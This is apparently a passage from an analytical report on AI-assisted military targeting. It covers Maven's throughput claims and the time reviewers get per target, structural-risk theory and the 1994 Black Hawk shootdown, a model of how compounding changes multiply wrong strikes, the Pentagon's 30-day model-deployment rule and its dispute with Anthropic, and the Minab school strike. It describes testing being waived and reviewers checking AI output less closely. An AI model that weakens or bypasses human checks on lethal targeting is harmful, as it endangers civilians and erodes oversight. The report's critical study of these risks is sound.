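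In the Maven demonstrations, the process starts when a user picks a target. Agents that scan continuously can start it themselves, so the number of options reaching a headquarters no longer depends on how many its staff request.

The announcement promises rigorous testing, but the "seconds" are better read as a goal than as a result. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. It also reports that the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out how each one fails. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence official outside the programme who works on intelligence security said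 that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

### Targets processed, nominated and struck

Throughput is the number of targets or decisions a pipeline handles in a given time. Published figures often mix up three counts. A force processes a target when its software or staff evaluate it, nominates it when someone proposes attacking it, and strikes it when a weapon is used against it. A force might process 5,000 targets in a day, nominate 1,000 and strike 300.

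The best-known figure is about labour and comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise. This is good evidence of a large saving in labour, though only in exercises where units fired at practice targets. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of 20 years of improvements in networks and satellites, and it doesn't show which cell made more mistakes. Tech Brew later repeated the figure as if it described the war in Iran.

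Accounts of Maven's speed often describe a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. The higher numbers come from Manson. GZERO Media (2026) reports her saying that the system could "process" around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites her book for an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official's claim that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Dividing 5,000 by both factors gives a starting point of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book for the 5,000. These reports therefore amount to one source, and the 5,000 refers to how many targets the system can process in a day rather than how many American forces have struck.

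Most of the Iran figures are counts of targets struck. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, but the Washington Post article they link to describes 1,000 targets struck, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Finding 1,000 new targets in a day would be much harder than striking 1,000 that staff had prepared before the war.

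The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the 38-day campaign, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, Klare reports. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave the same total. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes him on "13,000 targets" but also refers to 13,000 airstrikes. The number of targets and the number of airstrikes can differ, because one target may need several strikes. All these totals come from the government that carried out the attacks and use its own definition of a target.

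Those figures work out at about 340 targets a day. Stanley also said in a sworn statement, reported in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, that American forces used 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. The statement opposed a lawsuit against data centres owned by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so its account of how much the military needed Grok deserves some caution. But its count of targets is consistent with Bloomberg's. If American forces struck 1,000 of the targets on the first day, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three. A force working through a stock of prepared targets would probably slow down like this, though a shortage of missiles or aircraft could also explain the drop.

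It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the first day's total. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100 a day. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If he was comparing targets struck per day, American forces struck about 500 a day in 2003, without Maven. Manson herself said the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

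Figures from two other wars are for targets proposed or produced. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days in 2022, with a one-day record of 267. In Gaza, one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously, according to a former chief of staff of the Israeli military cited by Tech Brew.

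### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers, the same number of people as the exercise cell. Each works a 12-hour shift without breaks, and one person reviews each target. If a full check takes half an hour, like Major Brook's, their 240 hours of work a day are enough to check 480 targets.

| Targets per day | What the rate corresponds to | Minutes per target | Share that can get a full check |
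|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Implied capacity before Maven | 144 | All |
| 340 | Average struck per day in Iran | 42 | All |
| 1,000 | Struck on the first day in Iran; Maven's reported capacity before language models | 14.4 | 48% |
| 5,000 | Maven's reported capacity with language models | 2.9 | 10% |

A reviewer might open the folder, read the summary and glance at an image in 2.9 minutes, but tracing three reports to their origin or calling an analyst would take longer. Probasco describes Army leaders' goal as a higher rate of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision.

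The second row shows that fast software need not lead to rushed reviews. If the reviewers check only the targets the force is about to strike, they have 42 minutes for each on an average day. A person or program has to shorten the list first. A mistake at that stage mostly means missing a real target, which can get soldiers killed but does not lead to a strike on a food store.

A headquarters that receives 1,000 target nominations a day and fully checks 480 of them falls 520 further behind each day. After a week, 3,640 targets are waiting, which is more than seven days' work, and the information in their files is getting older. Verification now limits the whole pipeline, and the commander can add reviewers, drop targets or shorten the check.

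Other steps can become bottlenecks too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units which fire faster will run out of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up. According to Croxton, the Iran campaign showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. Stanley's biggest fear was running short of computing power. Breaking Defense reports that at one point Maven's users used in a day about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

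When reviewers run short of time, they can keep approving targets at the same rate while checking each one less. This is easier to overlook than a shortage of missiles or computing power, which stops work. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding. That is a well-informed reporter's judgement, and measuring the erosion would require data on how long reviewers spent on each target.

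### When spare capacity looks for targets

Being able to strike more can lead a force to look for more targets. Air units commonly promise planners a set number of flights each day, with a standard load of weapons. If they offer 200 flights, each able to strike one target, and the staff has only 150 well-documented targets, the other 50 flights look wasted. The commander may then ask for more targets, and targeteers may bring forward buildings they had set aside because the evidence was thin. The Israeli officer B. described the same pressure when recounting how Lavender's cut-off was lowered on days without enough targets.

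If automatic targeting produces a new list minutes after the last strike, the staff loses a pause in which someone might ask whether to continue. Kraus adds that efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. People may also treat a published count of targets as a measure of progress. Manson cited former defence secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy, and noted in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran despite the number of targets it had struck.

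The effect reverses when weapons are scarcer than targets. A force with 150 missiles and 1,000 candidate targets can drop every doubtful one, and good software makes it easier to find the 150 with the strongest evidence. Unlike a shortage of targets, a shortage of missiles can therefore protect civilians.

### What speed can protect

Some targets are exposed only briefly. A launcher that has left its shelter may fire within minutes, and a late decision not to strike it may lead to deaths at the port. In *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare*, Egozi cites defence sources who said that American and Israeli forces used AI to strike such "pop-up" targets in Iran. Klare reports that American officers also valued Maven's speed because repeated attacks kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

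Speeding up the other steps in a strike can leave more time to check the target. Suppose a rocket lorry will stay in view for 30 minutes. Finding it takes five minutes, and the missile takes four to arrive. If staff spend 20 minutes choosing a launcher and passing the order by voice, they have one minute left to confirm that the lorry carries rockets. Software that cuts those 20 minutes to two leaves 19 for the check. A force that rejected automation would have to guess what the lorry carries or let it go.

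Speed can also protect a force's own people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the Iran campaign, as Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. This is a commander's testimony, with no comparison to show what would have happened without the tool. Kraus recounts that a senior Maven team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, claimed that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". A program might well have recognised the friendly unit. But the team member also said that the machine can't be worse than a human, and the Patriot shootdowns are evidence against that.

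Civilians could gain the most from faster warnings. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems designed to detect people passing through a target area or the symbols on humanitarian sites, and to pause an attack when they find them. It does not measure how often these systems succeed. Software can watch every approach at once, while a person watching one screen may spot a child on a bicycle too late. Another Maven team member argued that ten civilians whom an American drone killed during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible that a faster warning could save civilians if it reached someone who could still stop the weapon.

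### Planning a day of air missions

The same trade-offs arise in work that does not involve choosing targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine how AI could help staff write the daily air tasking order, which is produced through the 72-hour process described earlier. The system they propose does not exist yet, so their figures for time saved are estimates.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to help least with weaponeering. They would leave that work to experienced people and give them a shared database so they don't have to chase information. Allocation suits software much better, because planners have to deliver weapons from bases to targets with a limited fleet, which resembles the problem FedEx and UPS solve for parcels. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a schedule in minutes and people could review and refine it in a few hours, compared with 12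 to 18 hours now. Writing the orders, which now takes six hours, would take little longer than reviewing them.

Late changes would also become easier. Planners now lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day. To add a bridge after that, they have to take two aircraft from another mission. Those aircraft need a tanker at a new time, the tanker was due to refuel six others, and each of the six may have an escort. People rarely have time to work through all these changes, but software can do so and give the planner several ways to fit the bridge in.

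If allocation took three hours instead of 15, the headquarters could use the 12 hours saved to strike sooner or to review the plan for longer. It could also lock the target list 24 hours before the flying day instead of 36, so that staff choose targets using information up to 12 hours newer. Reviewing for longer and locking the list later would improve checking without slowing the force.

Here too, the bottleneck would move, this time to the weaponeers and whoever checks the finished schedule. That check matters because a wrong fuel figure for one tanker can leave several crews short. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", a form of automation bias. The program also depends on data, much of which sits in spreadsheets at individual units, and the Army's ammunition reports have a reputation for being incomplete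 and inaccurate. A schedule produced quickly from yesterday's list of working aircraft may still assign some that can no longer fly.

Making changes easier can also lead commanders to request more of them. If adding a bridge as a target takes five minutes instead of a day of staff work, commanders who once asked only when the bridge was important may ask ten times a day, and pilots have to study a new route and target each time. If the headquarters has also cut planners because the software works faster, it may be unable to write the order by hand when the software fails.

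### Keeping the time for checking

The time AI saves can go to acting faster or to checking, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of pressure to make decisions with even fewer people and in even less time. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the aim of AI in command and control as "human decisions at machine speed", a pace that leaves no time to call an analyst. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that forces may trade human consideration for speed as these tools become normal. The saved time is therefore unlikely to go to checking unless a commander reserves it for that.

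The headquarters could approve no more targets than it had finished checking. In the earlier illustration, that would limit approvals to 480 a day. Further nominations would wait or drop off the list, and a target that had waited too long would need fresh information before anyone approved it. The headquarters would also need a separate, faster procedure for rocket lorries, so that their short deadlines did not rush decisions about warehouses, which do not move.

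A headquarters that automates planning has to keep the people this frees so that they can check the software's work. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which the Pentagon's AI office funded, argues that smaller, faster staffs generate better options and that people should verify the software's recommendations. A headquarters can do both only if it doesn't cut the people who verify. If software frees 100 planners and the headquarters retrains 80 of them as reviewers, it will have 100 reviewers instead of 20. At 5,000 targets a day, each target then gets 14.4 minutes of review again instead of 2.9. The reviewers would also need current sources that the software did not supply, since Major Allen could do little with extra time and the same summary.

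Commanders would also have to credit officers for rejecting bad targets. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour counts a dismissed target as a decision, so officers don't fall behind when they reject one. If a headquarters reports only targets struck, its officers get no credit for rejections. Manson argues that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether it vets its faster decisions adequately. A platform that already logs every order could record both the time spent and the number of sources.

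## Structural risk and how separate changes combine

Suppose a headquarters merges its target databases, buys software that nominates ten times as many targets, and gives its reviewers less time for each one. Three different offices make these changes, each for a good reason. The merged database ends the confusion between spreadsheets, the software finds rocket crews that analysts would have missed, and shorter reviews prevent a backlog. Even if the software works as promised and nobody breaks a rule, wrong strikes can become thousands of times more common, because the old checks worked well only with few targets, enough time and separate sources.

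### Accident, misuse and structure

Structural risk arises from how systems, people, organisations and rivals interact, rather than from one faulty part or one malicious user. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for this perspective because most analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a detector labels a charity's vans as rocket lorries. Misuse happens when someone uses a system unethically, such as when an officer knowingly enters a false report to get a building bombed.

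Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. But suppose the targeteer, the validation board and the lawyer all read the same outdated record of the warehouse, and none of them has time to check another source. The force bombs a food store even though the software and the staff all followed their instructions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much lower if one person or one component had behaved differently. In an accident or a case of misuse it would have been, but where the risk is structural it would have stayed about the same. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This requirement may have helped turn a crisis into a world war without any malfunction of the railways, though historians still dispute how much the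 timetables mattered.

Accidents and structural risks can overlap. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive.

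### Tight coupling

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures based on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its operators did not expect and cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) identifies tight coupling by whether a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties inevitably have serious accidents, because small failures combine and spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

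The 72-hour targeting process described earlier is fairly loosely coupled. If someone enters the wrong function for a building, days pass before an aircraft takes off, and several people have a chance to notice the error. On a platform where the same entry immediately changes the building's rank, the proposed weapon and the draft order, people have far less time to catch it.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts Perrow's two properties but rejects his pessimism. It argues that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, and that designers can also simplify a system or loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A military platform could allow similar time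 for correction by holding every changed target record for an hour before it reaches the strike list, with a separate route for urgent targets.

Backups protect a system only against failures with separate causes. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. The layers of human approval described earlier have the same limit.

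### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the crews had long experience and nearly all the equipment worked. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that investigators identified more than 130 mistakes but no single cause.

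An AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to keep track of all aircraft. One controller handled those on their way to the no-fly zone and was meant to hand them over at the boundary to a second controller, who handled those inside it. The helicopters usually stayed near the edge for a short time, so crews had stopped handing them over. This saved effort and did no harm until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone.

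Snook, an army officer who studied the case in the book *Friendly Fire*, calls this "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It is hard to stop because each shortcut seems to work. An officer reviewing an AI-DSS's suggestions might at first read every source behind them, then only the summaries after a month without an error, and after three months only glance at the map. Nothing goes wrong until a kind of case comes up that the software handles badly, and by then the written procedure no longer describes what the officer does.

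Several other arrangements over Iraq were sensible separately and dangerous together:

- The fighters had new anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. The helicopters therefore stayed on another frequency as a safety measure, but the fighter pilots' instructions did not tell them to switch to a compatible mode.
- Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before anyone else entered. The helicopters had an exemption, which nobody had explained to the fighter pilots.
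- When radar contact with the helicopters faded, the AWACS crew removed their symbol from the screen. Commanders on the ground saw the same display, and the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate position.
- The general in charge flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had gone out of his way to obtain the helicopters' schedules. The general assumed that every squadron had them, but the F-15 squadron did not.

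The lead F-15 pilot also made serious errors. He mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, did not make a second pass to check, and fired without waiting for the approval that the rules required. A second pass might have saved 26 people, but the radios, the exemption and the missing schedules would have remained for the next crew. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radars on to them. One careful pilot could have prevented this shootdown while leaving the chance of another almost unchanged, which is the distinction Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw.

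The case also shows the danger of units sharing too little data. A common map showing the helicopters' current positions would probably have saved them. A platform such as Maven can prevent this kind of mismatch, but a force also needs at least one check that does not depend on the common map.

### How three changes multiply wrong strikes

A hypothetical example shows how the changes at the headquarters combine. At first, its staff receive 100 target nominations a day, of which 2% are wrong. Three reviewers check each nomination, and each reviewer misses 10% of the errors. The checks are independent, so an error that gets past one reviewer is no more likely than any other error to get past the next. Each reviewer uses a different source. The targeteer watches that day's morning drone video, an analyst in another agency rechecks the intercepts, and the lawyer consults a separate list of protected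 sites.

All three miss an error only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time. Two wrong nominations a day therefore lead to 0.002 wrong strikes a day, or one every 500 days.

After the changes, the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, of which 2%, or 20, are wrong. The three reviewers are hurried, so each misses 30% of the errors instead of 10%. They also rely on one database, so an error that gets past one of them gets past all three. The result is 20 × 0.3 = 6 wrong strikes a day, 3,000 times as many as before, although the software's error rate has not changed.

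| What changes | Wrong nominations a day | Share that every check misses | Wrong strikes a day | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 1 |
| Volume | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 times |
| Time pressure | 2 | 2.7% | 0.054 | 27 times |
| Shared database | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 100 times |
| Volume and time pressure | 20 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 270 times |
| Time pressure and shared database | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 300 times |
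| Volume and shared database | 20 | 10% | 2 | 1,000 times |
| All three | 20 | 30% | 6 | 3,000 times |

The combined multiple is 10 × 100 × 3 = 3,000. Adding the separate multiples of 10, 27 and 100 gives only 137, while multiplying them gives 27,000. The second figure is too high because the multiple of 27 for time pressure assumes three independent checks. Time pressure triples the share of errors that each reviewer misses, so three independent checks together miss 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many. When the checks share a database, they act as one check, and time pressure multiplies the errors by only 3.

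None of the three offices would see this total by studying only its own change. The office that bought the software would expect one wrong strike every 50 days, and its supplier could truthfully report that accuracy had not changed.

Part of the increase occurs because the force carries out more strikes. If the checks let every good target through, the share of strikes that are mistakes also rises roughly 300-fold, from about 1 in 49,000 to 1 in 164. A commander might accept ten times as many mistakes in return for ten times the military effect, but the 300-fold rise in mistakes per strike brings no added military effect.

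### What a better tool would offset

AI may also make the nominations more accurate. Suppose a new model cuts the share that are wrong from 2% to 0.2%. The 1,000 daily nominations then contain two errors instead of 20, and the hurried reviewers with their shared database let through 0.6 a day instead of 6. The better tool prevents more than five wrong strikes a day, which is a strong reason to buy it. Its tenfold improvement cancels the tenfold rise in volume, but the other two changes still leave 300 times as many wrong strikes as at the start. Accuracy alone would restore the original rate of 0.002 wrong strikes a day only if the software were wrong no more than about once in 150,000 nominations.

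Separate sources would help slightly more than the better tool. With the original software and hurried reviewers, using separate sources would cut wrong strikes from 6 a day to 0.54. Restoring reviewers' time while they still share a database would cut the number only to 2. Using both the better tool and separate sources would cut it to 0.054.

The example assumes that the reviewers share either all their errors or none, but real cases usually fall in between. Suppose one in five wrong nominations comes from a mistake in the shared database, and reviewers can catch the rest independently. About 8% of errors would then get past all the hurried reviewers, which at the higher volume means 1.6 wrong strikes a day. Even this limited sharing therefore causes many of the wrong strikes.

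The assumption about the original headquarters is more doubtful. Lawyers and boards read the same target folder long before AI, and informers' reports already reached analysts by several routes. If the three old checks already shared all their data, the headquarters started with 0.2 wrong strikes a day and the increase is 30-fold. The 3,000-fold figure therefore shows how the changes combine, but it cannot be used as an estimate for any armed force. An estimate would require data on how often real reviewers miss errors, separately and together, which armed forces do not publish.

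### Rivalry and the 30-day rule

Competition with other countries gives all the offices a reason to hurry, so they can push in the same direction without anyone coordinating them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who knew that AI weapons could cause accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

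Suppose two rival forces can each field a new targeting system now or test it for six more months. Both would be better off if both tested, because neither would fall behind and both would make fewer mistakes. But if only one tests, the other has an advantage over it for those six months. Each therefore has a reason to field early whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with poorly tested systems and no lead. The incentive would change only if they could agree to wait and each could verify that the other was keeping the agreement.

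Even under competition, a military can have reason to slow down, because unreliable equipment also harms the force that uses it. A force has a strong incentive to find faults that would make it shoot down its own aircraft. The incentive is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, because the office that bought the software may never learn of their deaths. A Lawfare article quoted by Daily Planet similarly argues that militaries often leave others to suffer the consequences of experimentation and that secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the results.

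This pressure is turning into policy in the United States. In a memo signed by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The department argued that troops can't work with models that are months or years old, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

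The memo also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements, and it lists testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers". In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A presidential memorandum repeated the one-month requirement in June. As Kane and Chaudhry point out, the memorandum made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to an office or fund it.

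A good reason to replace a model quickly is that the new one may cut wrong nominations from 2% to 0.2%, in which case every month of delay leads to more deaths. Some testing also fits into 30 days. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 0.2% of the time, testers need it to get about 1,500 representative cases with known answers all right. Once people have built such a set, software can run it in hours. To be equally confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 cases. No set of cases would show how reviewers' habits drift over several months of working with the model.

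The department's incentives may matter more than the deadline. The memo requires monthly reports on how fast the department's leading projects deploy AI, and future funding depends largely on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI risk budget cuts. The memo does not require anyone to count wrong targets or errors that reviewers missed. A programme manager who delays a release to study such errors is in much the same position as Major Cole, whose headquarters ranked its officers by how much they delayed strikes.

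### The break with Anthropic

Until May 2026, the only frontier models the Pentagon had authorised for its most highly classified networks were the Claude models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Central Command used them through Maven in the war with Iran. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

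The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on Claude's use. Anthropic's terms banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The January memo told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the court's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

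On 27 February President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider. The campaign against Iran began on 28 February, so American staffs fought it using a model that their government had just decided to remove.

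Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

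Each side has so far won one court ruling, because the department made two designations under separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one designation in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The dispute affected the whole pipeline, whoever was right. In the WARBENCH test, language models from different companies differed in their refusals and legal compliance, so they are not interchangeable. Officers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong have to learn this again for its replacement, and instructions that kept the old model cautious may not work on the new one. Michael's remarks about users' preferences do not show whether those users now catch more errors or fewer.

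The switch also showed that the Pentagon could replace a model within months, which eases the concern about depending on any one supplier. In May it raised the number of authorised suppliers from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it did not expand its capacity to evaluate models to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days.

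Using more suppliers can make the checks more independent, for example if a second company's model looks for mistakes in the first model's assessment and can consult other sources. But all the models still reach Maven's users through the same platform. A headquarters can replace a language model more easily than Palantir's software, which stores the links between the headquarters' data and shapes its staff's daily routines. The January memo addresses this by requiring AI systems to have interfaces that let other companies replace parts of them.

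The dispute may also change what suppliers ask for, because a company that wants to restrict military use now knows that it may lose the work to competitors. The department would say that elected governments and the law should set those limits. But if suppliers stop insisting on their own limits, restrictions on military use will depend more on the law and the department's internal rules, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive some of those rules.

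### When two fast systems meet

A force can test its own software but not how an enemy's software will respond. Suppose a radar fault leads one side's system to report that enemy launchers are moving. That side puts its launchers on alert, the other side detects this and does the same, and the exchange continues during the two hours officers need to find the fault and telephone their counterparts.

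The two sides respond three times before the call if people take 40 minutes over each step, and 24 times if software cuts each step to five minutes. If each response is 10% stronger than the last, the level of alert rises by a third in the slow exchange and almost tenfold in the fast one. If each response is 10% weaker, the level of alert in the fast exchange falls to 8% of where it started, so speed can also calm a crisis sooner. The result depends on how each side's software and officers tend to respond. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

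Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, describe a related "fragility trap", in which a command system built mainly for speed may fail to recognise an unexpected event but still produce recommendations quickly. They argue that such a system should also be flexible and resilient, and that a force should deliberately stress it to learn where it breaks.

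In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how small wars might draw in great powers. They write that Cold War leaders contained such crises partly because they had hours to decide and could talk to each other. They think AI may shorten that time and weaken efforts to de-escalate, though it might also help governments manage crises. Their assessment relies on historical cases and judgement, since no two AI-equipped great powers have yet been through such a crisis.

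AI can raise the danger without taking part in the decision to fire. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of software that helps one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second country may fear losing its weapons and use them early in a crisis. A person would give that order, and the software would have worked as intended.

### Does "structural" explain too much?

After any disaster, an investigator can find incentives, deadlines and gaps between organisations. If every failure counts as structural, the label does not help predict the next one. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, found that Perrow's theory has this problem. Years without an accident do not refute it, because the accident may still come, and analysts can often choose a system boundary that makes an event count or not. They still think designers should use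 the perspective, because societies keep building systems as if it were wrong. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, is more critical, arguing that the theory covers few accidents, defines its terms badly and offers little guidance for policy.

These are good objections to a general theory that complex systems must fail, and to any structural explanation that makes no testable predictions. They have less force against a specific claim about a particular headquarters. The invented example predicts that two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss a given error 1% of the time, while two who share all their data will both miss it 10% of the time. Someone could measure this rate, and if it were near 1%, the worry about the shared database would be wrong for that headquarters. The example also predicts that separate sources will reduce errors more than extra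 time would.

The term should not excuse individuals either. The F-15 pilot was responsible for what he failed to check, and the senior officers were responsible for leaving the helicopters with incompatible radios.

A second objection is that military bureaucracies had all these faults before they used AI. The Black Hawk case supports this, since drift, mismatched procedures and false assumptions led to 26 deaths without any machine learning. Older headquarters also worked from outdated files, which became more outdated because the staff worked slowly. On this view, existing faults have carried over into the use of AI, and critics are comparing it with an ideal staff that never existed.

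Much of that is true, and it is why the increase in the example could be 30-fold instead of 3,000-fold, but a 30-fold increase still matters. The old process also limited the harm its faults could do. A staff that could prepare only 100 targets a day could not strike 1,000, and different offices' spreadsheets sometimes disagreed, which exposed errors. Software removes those limits along with the delays and mismatches that made the old process dangerous.

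A force can replace them deliberately. In the example, a headquarters with the better tool, unhurried reviewers and three separate sources could handle 1,000 nominations a day and make 0.002 wrong strikes, the same number as the old staff made with a tenth of the targets.

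## The strike on the school in Minab, stage by stage

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike is a hard test for the idea of structural risk. Several things seem to have gone wrong at once, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and much of what is known comes from anonymous officials.

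Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many bereaved parents said they first heard about the closure 30 minutes or less before the strike. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports often call it a girls' school.

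Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. In April, the Minab prosecutor replaced an earlier total of 168 with 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Lawfare gave at least 175 in the first weeks, and KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story, gave 182. The 182 seems to come from treating 168 as the number of children and adding 14 other people. Airwars' count is the most reliable because its researchers matched names to independent sources.

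The US government has come close to accepting responsibility for the strike but has not done so. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information.

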